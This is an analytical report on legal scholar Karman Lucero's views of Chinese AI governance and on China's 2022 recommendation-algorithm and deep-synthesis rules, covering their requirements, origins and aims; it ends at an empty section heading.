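# Karman Lucero on China's recommendation algorithm and deep synthesis rules

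## Who is Karman Lucero, and what has Lucero said about these rules?

Karman Lucero is an American legal scholar who studies how China governs technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). He is a Senior Fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and has published in Chinese under the name Lu Kai (陆凯). According to his profile on DigiChina, a Stanford site that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, he earlier researched the effects of AI on law and society at the Data & Society Research Institute. Before that, he worked on AI, telecommunications and criminal justice policy in Microsoft's US government affairs office. He holds a law degree from Columbia and once taught in a rural township in Yunnan. According to Data & Society, he has also worked at the US Treasury office that administers sanctions and with the United Nations body that assisted the Khmer Rouge trials.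 In a transcript on the Taiwanese site archive.tw, Lucero says he studies how China "engages in information control within its borders". Information control here means state efforts to decide what people see by removing, promoting or ranking content.

Two sets of Chinese rules relate directly to that interest. The first, in force since 2022, governs recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video, post or product for each user. The second, in force since 2023, governs deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for generating or altering media with algorithms, which includes deepfakes. Lucero's best-known work on Chinese AI policy predates both, and he appears to have published no commentary on either.

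### The regulator and its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator. It grew out of an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011. In 2014 the State Council gave it authority over online content nationwide, including enforcement power. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, so it is both a government agency and a Party organ. Besides policing content, it writes rules on data security, privacy and algorithms.

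The force of those rules depends on their rank in China's legal order. The Legislation Law, the country's statute on lawmaking, ranks legal instruments largely by the body that issues them. Laws, which the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the constitution. Administrative regulations from the State Council come next, followed by departmental rules from ministries and agencies of similar standing. A departmental rule must implement a higher law or regulation, and without that basis it may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties. The only penalties a ministry can create on its own authority are warnings, public criticism, and fines below a ceiling that the State Council sets. But a ministry can act faster because its rules need no vote in the legislature.

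The two sets of rules, known for short as the Recommendation Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions, are departmental rules. The CAC based them on statutes including the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Writers in English often call both texts "regulations", a word that in translations of Chinese law usually refers to rules issued by the State Council.

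The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, which is central to Lucero's work on China, is a policy plan that imposes no duties on companies. It sets targets for the size of the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030 and discusses the need for ethics and regulation.

The CAC issued the Recommendation Provisions with three other bodies, which DataGuidance's *China* names as the State Administration for Market Regulation and the ministries responsible for public security and for industry and information technology. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The "2021 regulation" and the "2022 regulation" on recommendation algorithms are the same text. The year varies because sources give two earlier dates. Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, gives 31 December 2021, while DataGuidance gives 4 January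 2022, the day of publication.

The CAC and two of those ministries issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions in November 2022, effective 10 January 2023. According to China Briefing's *China to Regulate Deep Synthesis (Deepfake) Technology Starting 2023*, the provisions contain 25 articles in five chapters and cover both the companies that offer deep synthesis services and those that supply the technology.

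The CAC runs the algorithm registry, a filing system in which providers must describe their algorithms and submit a self-assessment if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning that they can shape opinion or move people to act. The Recommendation Provisions created the registry, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions also direct providers to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) later counted both sets of rules among China's three most concrete and impactful regulations on algorithms and AI, along with a draft regulation on generative AI. It identified information control as a central goal of all three, but noted that the recommendation rules also cover issues such as price discrimination and the treatment of workers whose shifts an algorithm schedules.

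### Lucero's writings and interviews

Lucero set out his views on China most fully in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future* (Lucero, 2019), a 78-page article published in the *Columbia Journal of Asian Law* in autumn 2019, more than two years before the Recommendation Provisions. The article examines the plans, agency appointments and technical standards through which China had by then set out to govern AI, and argues that they served rhetorical and political goals more than substantive ones. Lucero uses "AI governance" broadly, to cover the state's efforts to control and encourage AI as well as its own use of AI, for instance in predictive policing.

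His next article, *美国算法治理政策与实施进路* (Lucero, 2020), is explicitly about algorithms. It surveys US law for Chinese readers, and the English original was titled *Background Report on Governance of Algorithms in the United States*. He presented a draft at a workshop on algorithm governance at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences on 18 October 2019, and the journal *Global Law Review* published a translation the following year. Lucero was therefore discussing the regulation of algorithms with Chinese legal scholars well before the CAC released its draft rules on recommendation in August 2021, though nothing suggests that his survey influenced the draft rules.

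Lucero's survey focuses on how decentralised US regulation of AI was. Lucero writes that the executive branch had not adopted a centralised, command-and-control approach, and that no single agency was responsible for regulating algorithms. The Food and Drug Administration dealt with medical software and the Securities and Exchange Commission with automated investment advice. The Federal Trade Commission handled privacy and had fined Facebook $5 billion. Much of the activity was in states and cities. Forty states had laws or executive orders on self-driving cars, and San Francisco had barred its police from using facial recognition. China has since taken a centralised approach to recommendation algorithms, with one lead regulator and a single set of rules covering social media, shopping and news.

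Lucero also summarises more than twenty court decisions, because part of regulation in the United States happens through private lawsuits. Michigan residents, for example, sued their state after an automated system wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people for benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of terrorist attacks argued that Facebook had supported a terrorist organisation because its algorithms distributed the group's content. The federal appeals court held that building an algorithm for matching users did not amount to developing what the group posted. A Chinese provider would find it harder to use that defence. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Recommendation Provisions require providers to ensure that their algorithms do not "endanger national security or the social public interest". Lucero does not make this comparison, since his survey predates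 the Chinese rules.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that Congress was then debating, is a closer parallel. As Lucero describes it, the bill would have required companies to set up internal bodies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems, and to publish regular reports on accuracy, bias, privacy and security. The Chinese registry also relies on companies to assess themselves, but they submit the results to the regulator. Lucero concludes that algorithm governance in the United States mostly fits within existing legal structures, with new arguments and new kinds of regulation where the old ones fall short.

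After 2020, Lucero's public record is mostly about relations between China and the United States. On 9 August 2024 Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion essays to newspapers, published his *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*. The essay begins with the arms and space races of the Cold War. Lucero argues that political and institutional constraints will keep limiting official talks between Washington and Beijing on AI governance, and that unofficial channels between experts could achieve much more. He has first-hand experience of such channels and a stake in them. Yale Center Beijing credits him with organising several "track 1.5" and "track 2" dialogues, which are meetings of officials with outside experts and of outside experts alone, respectively.

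Two interviews followed in 2025. Wang (2025), in *AI devt in China, the US should be two galaxies*, interviewed Lucero for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, open-source models and that year's AI summit in Paris. Fudan University in Shanghai published the other, Xiao's (2025) *Interview with Karman Lucero*, in October. It covers his views on global AI governance, on the chips, power and skills that most countries lack, and on governments' wish to control their own data. Lucero mentions a US policy "expected" in July, so he must have answered the questions by early summer. Yang's *人工智能治理的现状与前景访谈(二)* contains the same material under a different interviewer's name, so the two pages should count as one interview.

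### Direct comment on the 2022 rules

Searches in English and Chinese turn up no article, press quotation or interview in which Lucero discusses the Recommendation Provisions, the Deep Synthesis Provisions or the algorithm registry. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, has a biographical page for him but shows no article on the subject. He may well have discussed the rules in a lecture or on a podcast. Two events, at least one of them in 2026, covered topics that would have been hard to discuss without mentioning the rules.

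One was a talk in Beijing on 18 May, most likely in 2026, with Han Wu, a partner at the Chinese law firm King & Wood. Yale Center Beijing announced that the talk would compare how the two countries regulate AI inputs, such as personal data and copyrighted work, and outputs, "including deepfakes and misinformation". The speakers were to discuss how each country's legal system might have handled real disputes from the other. Deepfakes are the main subject of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but the only available record is the announcement, which predates the talk and so doesn't show whether Lucero discussed the provisions.

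The other was a lecture at Nanchang University on 17 June 2026. Nanchang University Law School reports in *Yale Law School Paul Tsai China Center Senior Fellow Karman Lucero Visits* (2026) that Lucero named "authority" and "capacity" as the two key factors in governing technology. He described the American system through the federal government, the states, the courts and non-governmental organisations, in much the same order as in his 2020 survey. He then explained China's framework, its relevant laws and their main characteristics. The school's summary mentions no particular Chinese rule.

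Lucero came closest to judging Chinese regulation as it stood after 2022 in the *Global Times* interview. Asked what drives innovation in China, Lucero told Wang that "the balance of the regulatory environment allows for AI development", particularly for smaller companies, but added "for now". The remark is a single sentence in a state newspaper about whether companies have room to build AI, and it does not address how the rules affect the information people see.

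The sections that follow therefore apply Lucero's general argument from 2019 to rules that did not exist at the time. A footnote in his 2019 article gives some basis for doing so. In it, Lucero explains that the regulations he discusses do not always claim to regulate AI. Some govern online environments that many people, bots and automated systems produce together, and he suggests that such environments could themselves count as "artificial intelligence". A feed ranked by an algorithm fits that description well. The difficulty is that Lucero drew many of his conclusions from plans and standards, whereas the 2022 rules put binding duties on named kinds of companies.

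Lucero did not contribute to DigiChina's expert forum on the draft recommendation rules, though readers might attribute its comments to him because the site hosts his profile. DigiChina asked three specialists to assess the draft on 27 August 2021, the day the CAC released it. *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (Toner, 2021) includes comments from Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology law at Leiden University; and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy whose earlier work Lucero cites in his 2019 article.

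## What does Lucero argue about how China regulates AI?

In the 2019 article, Lucero argues that China's early AI policy did more to establish who may define AI and its proper uses than to set workable rules. He thinks the policy's vagueness helps the central government in the short run, because officials can decide later what counts as compliance. He predicts, mostly in terms of what "might" or "could" happen, that the vagueness will gradually weaken the agencies, courts and companies through which the government acts.

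### "AI" as a legal term

Lucero first points out that AI has no agreed definition. The experts he quotes describe it as anything from a mix of disciplines to a set of techniques for making existing processes smarter, and a court couldn't use any of their descriptions to decide what a law on AI covers. Laws on human conduct usually forbid particular acts, such as murder. Lucero doubts that ordering AI to be "ethical" would mean any more than ordering people to be good.

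Lucero gives the example of a crash caused by a self-driving car. A court could treat the software as the manufacturer's property or agent and hold the manufacturer liable, or treat it as the owner's tool and hold the owner liable. Calling the software "AI" doesn't help the court choose. The label fits so many things that a law on "AI" could cover almost everything, or could have almost no effect because nobody could apply it consistently. This objection is weaker against a rule that names a function, such as recommending videos, as China's 2022 rule does.

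### The 2017 development plan

The State Council's 2017 plan distinguished "core" from "related" AI industries in its targets but didn't make clear how the two differ. It also called for preliminary AI laws and regulations by 2025 and a more comprehensive set by 2030, with little detail about what they would contain. In Lucero's reading, the State Council was using the plan to address two audiences. It was telling other countries that China would lead in both AI technology and the rules for it, and telling Chinese companies, ministries and local governments that AI would help solve economic and social problems and that the centre would stay in charge.

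Local governments copied the plan. Fujian province promised more than 50 nationally influential AI businesses and Sichuan promised 30, while Guangdong forecast a core industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2025. A Tsinghua University report counted at least 845 provincial policy documents on AI. Lucero complains that the report measured success almost entirely by how much officials talked about AI.

Lucero calls this a contest over rhetoric, because who is ahead depends on how AI is defined, and a government that controls the definition can declare itself the winner. The investor Kai-Fu Lee divided AI into four areas and found China leading, or about to lead, in three. The researcher Jeffrey Ding compared hardware, research, data and companies, and scored China's potential at 17 against 33 for the United States.

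Lee also argued that the plans "have teeth", since they set deadlines and targets that ambitious officials would try to meet. Lucero reports some evidence for this. Alibaba pledged $15 billion for research laboratories around the world, including in Beijing, and Hubei province's plan included 100 million yuan a year for an innovation centre. The plans clearly influenced spending, but Lucero is still right that they contained little about how anyone would govern AI.

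### AI as a means of control

Chinese governments have long struggled to make local officials carry out central policy. Lucero argues that the leadership sees AI as a remedy, because software can collect information directly from the public and perhaps carry out policy without local officials. His examples include predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. That system gathers data on more than 13 million people from ethnic and religious minorities, and the authorities have used it to justify detaining over a million Uyghurs. Lucero is more cautious about the social credit system, which was meant to reward and punish people and firms according to their "trustworthiness". In 2019 it was a scattered set of pilot programmes with no single national score.

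Controlling AI also requires controlling the companies that build it. The government pressed technology firms to sell it small stakes, called "special management shares", which could give it a board seat and make it easier to monitor content on their platforms. Regulators also enforced content rules more strictly. After a crackdown in 2018, the news aggregator Toutiao promised to hire 4,000 more censors and to make sure its content respected socialist values.

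Other platforms censored themselves. The microblogging site Weibo repeatedly removed LGBT material for fear of breaking content rules, and Tencent's WeChat automatically filtered politically sensitive posts. The video app Douyin removed Peppa Pig content after the character became a "subversive" symbol, though Lucero says it is unclear whether the government ordered this. He concludes that platforms carry out most online censorship, and that vague rules lead them to remove more than the law requires.

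All of these cases concern removal. Lucero does not examine how platforms rank or promote content, which the Recommendation Provisions address. He attributes the Toutiao crackdown to "online content regulators" and does not name the CAC.

### Agencies and standards

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an office to carry out the development plan. The office's 15 members were eight ministries and commissions, four scientific bodies and three organisations with military roles. Lucero presents them as the institutions responsible for regulating AI, but finds no clear division of work among them. For example, if someone hacks a self-driving car and causes an accident, the case concerns transport, cybersecurity, public safety and national security at once.

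The 15 bodies were in charge of a development plan, so it is unsurprising that they did not include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. But its absence led Lucero to look for AI regulation mainly in industrial policy. The CAC later issued the binding rules on algorithms.

Lucero found that most instruments explicitly regulating AI in 2019 were technical standards. Companies have no strict legal duty to follow them, but officials rely on them in reviews and approvals. His main example is the Personal Information Security Specification, a privacy standard that took effect in May 2018. The analyst Samm Sacks thought it might reach further than the European Union's data protection law, but Hong Yanqing, one of the standard's chief drafters, said it was meant to be more permissive. The text required explicit consent to collect sensitive data, yet Hong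 said implied consent was enough.

The standard restricts companies, while other laws let the state collect information for national security. Lucero therefore describes Chinese privacy law as a "monopoly on the legitimate use of personal information concentrated in the state". He expected AI law to develop the same way. Companies would keep building and using AI, but the state would decide which uses were legitimate.

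### Strategic ambiguity

Lucero uses "strategic ambiguity" for the power that vague law gives the central government over agencies and companies. He acknowledges that others used the phrase before him. Elsa Kania, for example, applied it to China's position on autonomous weapons. He argues that the central government can change what it counts as compliance and punish whoever falls short. Companies can't be sure where the limits are, so they do more than the written rules require and build ties with officials who can tell them what the rules mean. If a local office gets something wrong, the central government can correct it, and so always appears to have been right.

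The e-commerce law, for example, requires companies to delete users' data but also to keep data for government investigations. The cybersecurity law requires companies to get consent before collecting personal information but lets the government demand that information. Companies can't resolve these conflicts by reading the statutes, so they have to guess what officials want.

### Institutional decay

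The same vagueness can also confuse the people who have to apply the rules, a problem Lucero calls "chaotic ambiguity". He fears that it leads to institutional decay, which he defines in the article's abstract as a process in which complexity, ambiguity and transaction costs limit institutions' capacity "to rapidly, clearly, and effectively gather and share information and delineate tasks".

Information becomes less reliable because officials already adjust figures to please their superiors, and a province's AI development, unlike a high-speed railway, has no clear point of completion. Political pressure adds to the problem. President Xi's anti-corruption campaign had investigated 2.7 million officials and punished more than 1.5 million. Many officials responded by avoiding decisions, and the leadership then began to treat inaction as a form of corruption too. Agencies may also lose track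 of their own mandates. Lucero asks whether the science ministry and the industry ministry would work together on AI or compete for the credit.

Two of Lucero's examples concern the state's own use of AI. China's highest court was considering a system that would compare judges' decisions with similar cases and warn of "abnormal judgments". Lucero worries that judges would start following the software instead of applying the law to the case before them. The second example, a system called Zero Trust, drew on more than 150 government databases to identify officials whose behaviour looked corrupt. A researcher on the project admitted that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. Officials who could lose their careers without a reason they could understand would probably become still more cautious.

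Lucero compares the push for AI with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to overtake other countries in farming and industry. Officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, but economists later estimated it at about 215 million, and a catastrophic famine followed. Lucero seriously doubts that AI policy could end in famine, but he worries that officials will again report success where there is none, and that the central government will lose its ability to notice and fix problems.

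### Regulating particular uses

Lucero recommends that governments avoid the phrase "AI" in regulation and instead specify which uses of the technology, and which effects on people, they want to control. For example, the transport ministry could write safety and liability rules for self-driving cars, and the education ministry could write privacy rules for automated tutors. Agencies would need the capacity to enforce such rules, and companies the capacity to follow them. He also wants businesses and civil society groups to feel safe discussing the harm that AI does.

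Most of Lucero's models for regulating algorithms are American. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions by city agencies, and Maine requires disclosure of any algorithm used in audits during human services fraud investigations. Courts and advocacy groups can respond to problems as they appear, without waiting for a national plan. In 2019, Lucero knew of no civil case in China brought by an individual over the unfair use of an algorithm.

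The proposal is hard to transfer to China because it relies on independent courts and outside pressure, and Lucero explains that the Communist Party rejects judicial independence as a Western idea. The American approach also has a gap on recommendation algorithms. In his 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, Lucero notes that two Supreme Court decisions that year support treating algorithmic content moderation as protected speech, so "the bar would be quite high for regulatory intrusion".

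### Does vagueness weaken institutions?

Vague law can also be useful when legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, because it lets them set broad duties and leave the details to a faster-moving agency. China's response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, fits this description. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the government drafted rules on generative AI, revised them significantly and brought them into force on 15 August 2023. Badly decayed institutions would struggle to work that quickly. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, similarly describes a Chinese system that developed in stages alongside the technology.

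From the 1980s, China's leaders let selected areas try out reforms before applying them nationwide. In a footnote to the 2019 article, Lucero distinguishes this from strategic ambiguity, in which officials apply the same legal wording differently in different places. Strategic ambiguity mainly gives the central government more discretion, rather than giving lower-level officials room to learn as local experiments do. Loose wording helps regulators adapt only if they can make mistakes safely. Lucero cites Yuen Ang of the University of Michigan, who argues that Xi's strict discipline makes it harder for the bureaucracy to respond flexibly.

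Lucero's argument is therefore compatible with one central agency making rules quickly. Better evidence against it would show that companies can predict officials' decisions, that agencies share information, and that officials report failures. Lucero measures none of these directly. Much of the article's evidence of decay concerns Chinese politics generally, such as the anti-corruption campaign or the rise in street protests from 10,000 in 1994 to 120,000 in 2008. Some of it predates the AI plans, so it can't show that AI policy caused the decline. Lucero also leaves open whether vague principles create rivalry among agencies or whether drafters write vaguely because the agencies already compete. The case that vagueness leads companies to over-comply is stronger because it rests on what Weibo and other platforms did.

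### Lucero's views in 2024 and 2025

Lucero appears to mention the CAC's later rules only once in his published work, in the Project Syndicate essay, where he writes that the agency "has issued stringent regulations on the use of algorithms, deepfakes, and AI-generated content". He does not name or assess any of these rules. The word "stringent" differs sharply from his 2019 description of policies that were mainly rhetorical.

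In his 2025 interview with Xiao at Fudan University, Lucero says that hard law can sometimes provide "clarity and stability that encourages investment", but that flexible standards may suit early-stage or experimental fields better. He advises countries to develop "local regulatory capacity and adaptability" instead of seeking one solution that fits everywhere. "Local" here seems to mean national, since he is speaking of individual countries and the Chinese version uses a word for "home-grown". His position is close to his earlier case for regulating by context, but he is more willing here to see flexibility as a strength. He gives this advice in general terms and does not say how well China follows it.

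He also tells Xiao that AI models inevitably pick up "cultural biases and political assumptions" from their training data. He understands why governments want AI to reflect their own values, but warns that such demands will divide the world further. In 2019 he wrote about the state's power to define AI. In the interview he addresses a related issue, the political content of the models themselves, but does not discuss censorship in China.

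### What has changed since 2019

China now has binding rules on particular uses of AI. Besides the 2022 rules, it has regulated AI companions, which are chatbots designed for emotional relationships (Feng, 2026, *What to Know About China’s First AI Companion Rules*). This approach is close in form to what Lucero recommended. By July 2023, *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) presented China as a leader in AI regulation from which other governments might learn. The claim that Chinese AI policy is mostly rhetoric describes 2019 and no longer holds for the country's regulation as a whole.

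Courts have also become more active in AI than Lucero expected. He thought they would probably lack the motivation or capacity to expand their role. In June 2026 a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* described a Hangzhou case in which a court ruled that a company had illegally dismissed a man who checked the quality of a language model's work. The company had argued that AI could now do much of his job. The Supreme People's Court has since issued an opinion on liability for AI. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the opinion makes providers of generative AI programs liable for harm only if they were at fault. Both developments concern the duties of companies, so they don't show that courts can restrain the state's own use of AI, which was Lucero's larger worry.

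China still has no comprehensive AI law. ChinaFile's contributors describe three drafts by academic groups and say it is uncertain whether any will become official. One contributor repeats Lucero's 2019 point that "artificial intelligence" means many different things. The same contributor sees China's generative AI rules as a continuation of its earlier internet regulation, with its focus on controlling information and regulating the market.

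## What do the rules require, and what aims do they show?

The term "artificial intelligence" never appears in the Recommendation Provisions, as Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, points out. The drafters defined their subject by what the software does. Article 2 of the final text, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives in English, covers five types of algorithm that provide information to users:

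- generative or synthetic algorithms, which make text, images, audio or video;
- personalised recommendation, which chooses items for a particular user;
- ranking and selection, which puts items in order or picks them for a list;
- search filtering, which decides what a search returns;
- dispatching and decision-making, which assigns work such as deliveries and rides.

The article adds "other such algorithmic technologies", so the list is not exhaustive. Video feeds, search engines, online shops and delivery apps are all subject to the same set of duties. The first type overlaps with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

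### Duties on recommendation algorithms

Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that fits the Party's line. The text defines neither phrase, but Article 11 lists where providers must actively show information that fits mainstream values: front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Article 11 also requires providers to have a way for staff to intervene manually.

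Article 14 bars providers from using algorithms to block information, over-recommend it, or manipulate topic lists and search rankings in ways that influence public opinion or evade supervision. A platform must adjust its trending list to favour approved values but may not adjust it to sway opinion for its own ends, and the rules contain no test for telling the two apart.

Providers must keep a database of features for recognising unlawful and harmful material, stop unlawful material from spreading and report it (Article 9). They may not use keywords from unlawful or harmful material to build a user's interest profile (Article 10). Providers that carry news need a licence and may distribute news only from state-approved outlets (Article 13).

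Chapter III protects users from the platforms. Article 17 requires providers to offer either recommendations not based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags the system has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights, the provider must give that user an explanation. Article 8, in an earlier chapter, bans models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and Article 18 again bans leading minors into addiction.

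Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. Triolo, commenting on the draft in DigiChina's expert forum, explained that Chinese platforms had charged more to returning customers and to people with expensive phones. Article 20 requires companies that dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and hours.

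### Duties on synthetic media

The Deep Synthesis Provisions cover much more than deepfakes. In the English text reproduced in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), the definition in Article 23 includes question-and-answer chatbots, music generation and the restoration of old images.

Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish (Article 9). Neither providers nor users may make or spread "fake news information" (Article 6), which the provisions do not define. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to notify the person whose face or voice is edited and to obtain that person's separate consent (Article 14). Article 14 does not require the provider to check that the user did so.

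The deep synthesis rules require two kinds of label. Article 16 requires a technical mark on everything users generate or edit, in a form that doesn't interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public, such as cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing or hiding either kind.

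The provisions did not specify how the labels should be designed. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, add these details. A synthetic video must have a visible notice at its start and around the player. The file's metadata, the descriptive data stored inside it, must include the provider's name or code and a content number.

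The 2025 measures also give duties to platforms that only distribute content. A platform must check the metadata of uploaded files and tell viewers that an item is synthetic if the metadata shows it. If only the uploader declares it, the platform must say that the item may be synthetic. If the platform only detects traces of generation, it must mark the item as suspected synthetic content. Uploaders must declare synthetic content. As an exception, a provider may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

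### A short-video app under both sets of rules

Both sets of rules may apply to a single app, such as one with a personalised video feed, a trending list, a shop and a face-swapping tool. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), lists short-video recommendation under the Recommendation Provisions and says short-video platforms may also fall under the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

The rules require an app's first screen to feature material that fits mainstream values. The app can personalise the feed below it, but must explain in general terms how the feed works and let users turn personalisation off. It must also have a procedure for staff to change the trending list by hand. It may not use customers' buying habits to set unreasonable prices.

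The user then puts an actor's face on a dancer and posts the clip. Before the clip is published, the app must have verified the user's identity, prompted the user to get the actor's consent, and reviewed both the input and the result for illegal content. It adds the hidden mark and the visible label. If someone reposts the clip on a second app, that app must read the metadata and add its own notice. The ban on fake news applies to labelled content too, so a clip that imitated a news broadcast about an invented event would still be prohibited.

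Some of these duties are hard to reconcile with how such apps work. In 2021, when the recommendation rules were still a draft, Toner gave the example of Douyin, whose algorithm serves video after video to keep people watching. Toner asked how that fits with a ban on addictive design. Deleting tags might change little, since the feed also depends on which videos a person watches and for how long. Switching off personalisation would work, but Toner doubted that many people would want to, because recommendation is central to enjoying the app. The final text kept these duties without settling what counts as addiction or as a tag.

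### How the rules came about

Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to a dispute over the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, told the magazine *Caijing* that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not instil values in its readers. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied that month that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. In April 2018, during the crackdown Lucero describes in his 2019 article, the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

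According to Sheehan, the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. Article 11, which requires manual intervention, looks like a direct response. CAC rules had already directed platforms to adjust trending lists by hand and "actively present" positive information in December 2019, two years before the Recommendation Provisions appeared.

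The rules on synthetic media began with face-swapping. In February 2019 a video that put the actress Yang Mi's face on another performer went viral, and that August the face-swapping app Zao briefly became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. In November the CAC issued rules requiring labels on false video and audio made with deep learning. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as subjects for legislation.

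The protection for workers has a different origin. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, describe a September 2020 investigation by the magazine *Renwu* into Meituan and Ele.me, which together held almost 98% of the food delivery market. The magazine reported that the companies' algorithms set such short delivery times that drivers sped and ran red lights to avoid fines. The article drew more than three million views on Weibo within a month. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" for delivery times and adopt a "moderate" one. The draft recommendation rules followed in August.

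Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had led to the clause on workers. This is unusually direct evidence of public influence, although the advisers are unnamed. Sheehan lists the clause among the changes made during drafting, but it was already in the published draft as Article 17, so the outcry must have had its effect before the formal public consultation.

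In response, Meituan stated in its public registry filing that it shows the longest of four estimated delivery times, and Ele.me stated in its filing that it does not use the minimum time. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan does not claim that drivers' lives improved much, and cites anecdotal evidence that the work remains gruelling.

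Companies also tried to influence the rules. In a May 2020 report, Tencent's research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific label that stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media, and asked governments not to regulate hastily. The CAC used Tencent's term in its draft of January 2022. Sheehan cannot say how the term got there. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked it up from policy debate. The new name may also have worked against Tencent's interests, because the CAC adopted the report's wide definition along with it and so regulated far more than face swaps.

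### Information control and consumer protection

Creemers argued in 2021 that the draft recommendation rules extended content control beyond censorship and propaganda to how platforms present and prioritise permitted content. Selection matters much more now that online content is so abundant. The 2019 rules had begun to regulate it, but the Recommendation Provisions go further because they cover the user profiles and ranking systems that determine what appears on the page.

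Creemers also observed that the draft covered internet companies and was not meant to address government bodies' use of algorithms, and the final text has the same scope. The provisions let a shopper object to an algorithm that raises prices but offer nothing to someone whom a police algorithm has flagged. According to Sheehan, one expert the CAC consulted while developing the registry pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use, but China's registry collects filings from companies instead.

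Control of information does not explain everything in the rules. The clause on delivery workers' rest and pay does little to shape what people read, and neither does the ban on price discrimination or the clause against monopolistic conduct. Sheehan attributes the monopoly clause to the market regulator joining as a co-signatory. Creemers also saw other motives in the draft, including privacy, workers' rights and the Party's paternalistic concern for morality online.

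Consumer protection is partly connected to the concern over information, though. The CAC monitors online discussion, and Sheehan thinks this makes it especially responsive to public anger. The political mood was turning against large technology companies when *Renwu* published its article, and the government began a campaign against them late that year. The government took up the article's complaint, but police detained delivery workers who pressed it independently by organising strikes. The CAC also weakened users' protection when it dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final text. On this evidence, concern over information explains why the CAC began to regulate algorithms, and public and commercial pressure explains much of what it added.

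### Lucero's argument applied to the texts

Any comparison of these provisions with Lucero's views is an inference from his 2019 article. In one respect the drafters did what he urged, because they regulated specific functions (recommending, dispatching, face-swapping and voice-cloning) instead of "AI". A court or company can usually tell whether a product performs one of those functions.

Lucero wanted ministries to write rules for their own fields, but the Recommendation Provisions cover both news feeds and delivery riders, under one lead regulator. A labour ministry draft comes closer to his model. Its 54 articles, proposed in October 2026, would require platforms to explain their algorithms to workers and have a human review any decision to ban an account (Yicai Global, *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*, 2026).

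The rules use open-ended political terms, as Lucero's account of strategic ambiguity would predict. "Mainstream value orientations", "positive energy" and, in Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, "the correct political direction" let officials decide afterwards what a platform should have promoted. These terms are not very strong evidence for his explanation, because the CAC was using similar language in 2019 and drafters may have carried it over by habit.

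Regulators have also clarified some of the vague articles more than others. The duty to protect workers' "lawful rights and interests" is as vague as anything in the text, but it became more concrete in January 2026, when the CAC issued a trial list of prohibited algorithm practices for delivery, ride-hailing and shopping platforms. By May, according to China Daily's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), major platforms had promised not to assign orders by a worker's age or gender, and had largely ended fines for late deliveries. The labelling duties also became more exact. The later rules on labels and companions did not comparably clarify "positive energy", which suggests that ambiguity lasts longest where the subject is political.

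China may change its practice of writing separate rules for separate uses. In July 2026 the CAC proposed an overhaul of the general rules on internet information services, which both sets of provisions cite as a legal basis. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the proposal would expand the rules from 27 articles to 94 and create a single framework for online services.

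### The 2026 measures on human-like AI

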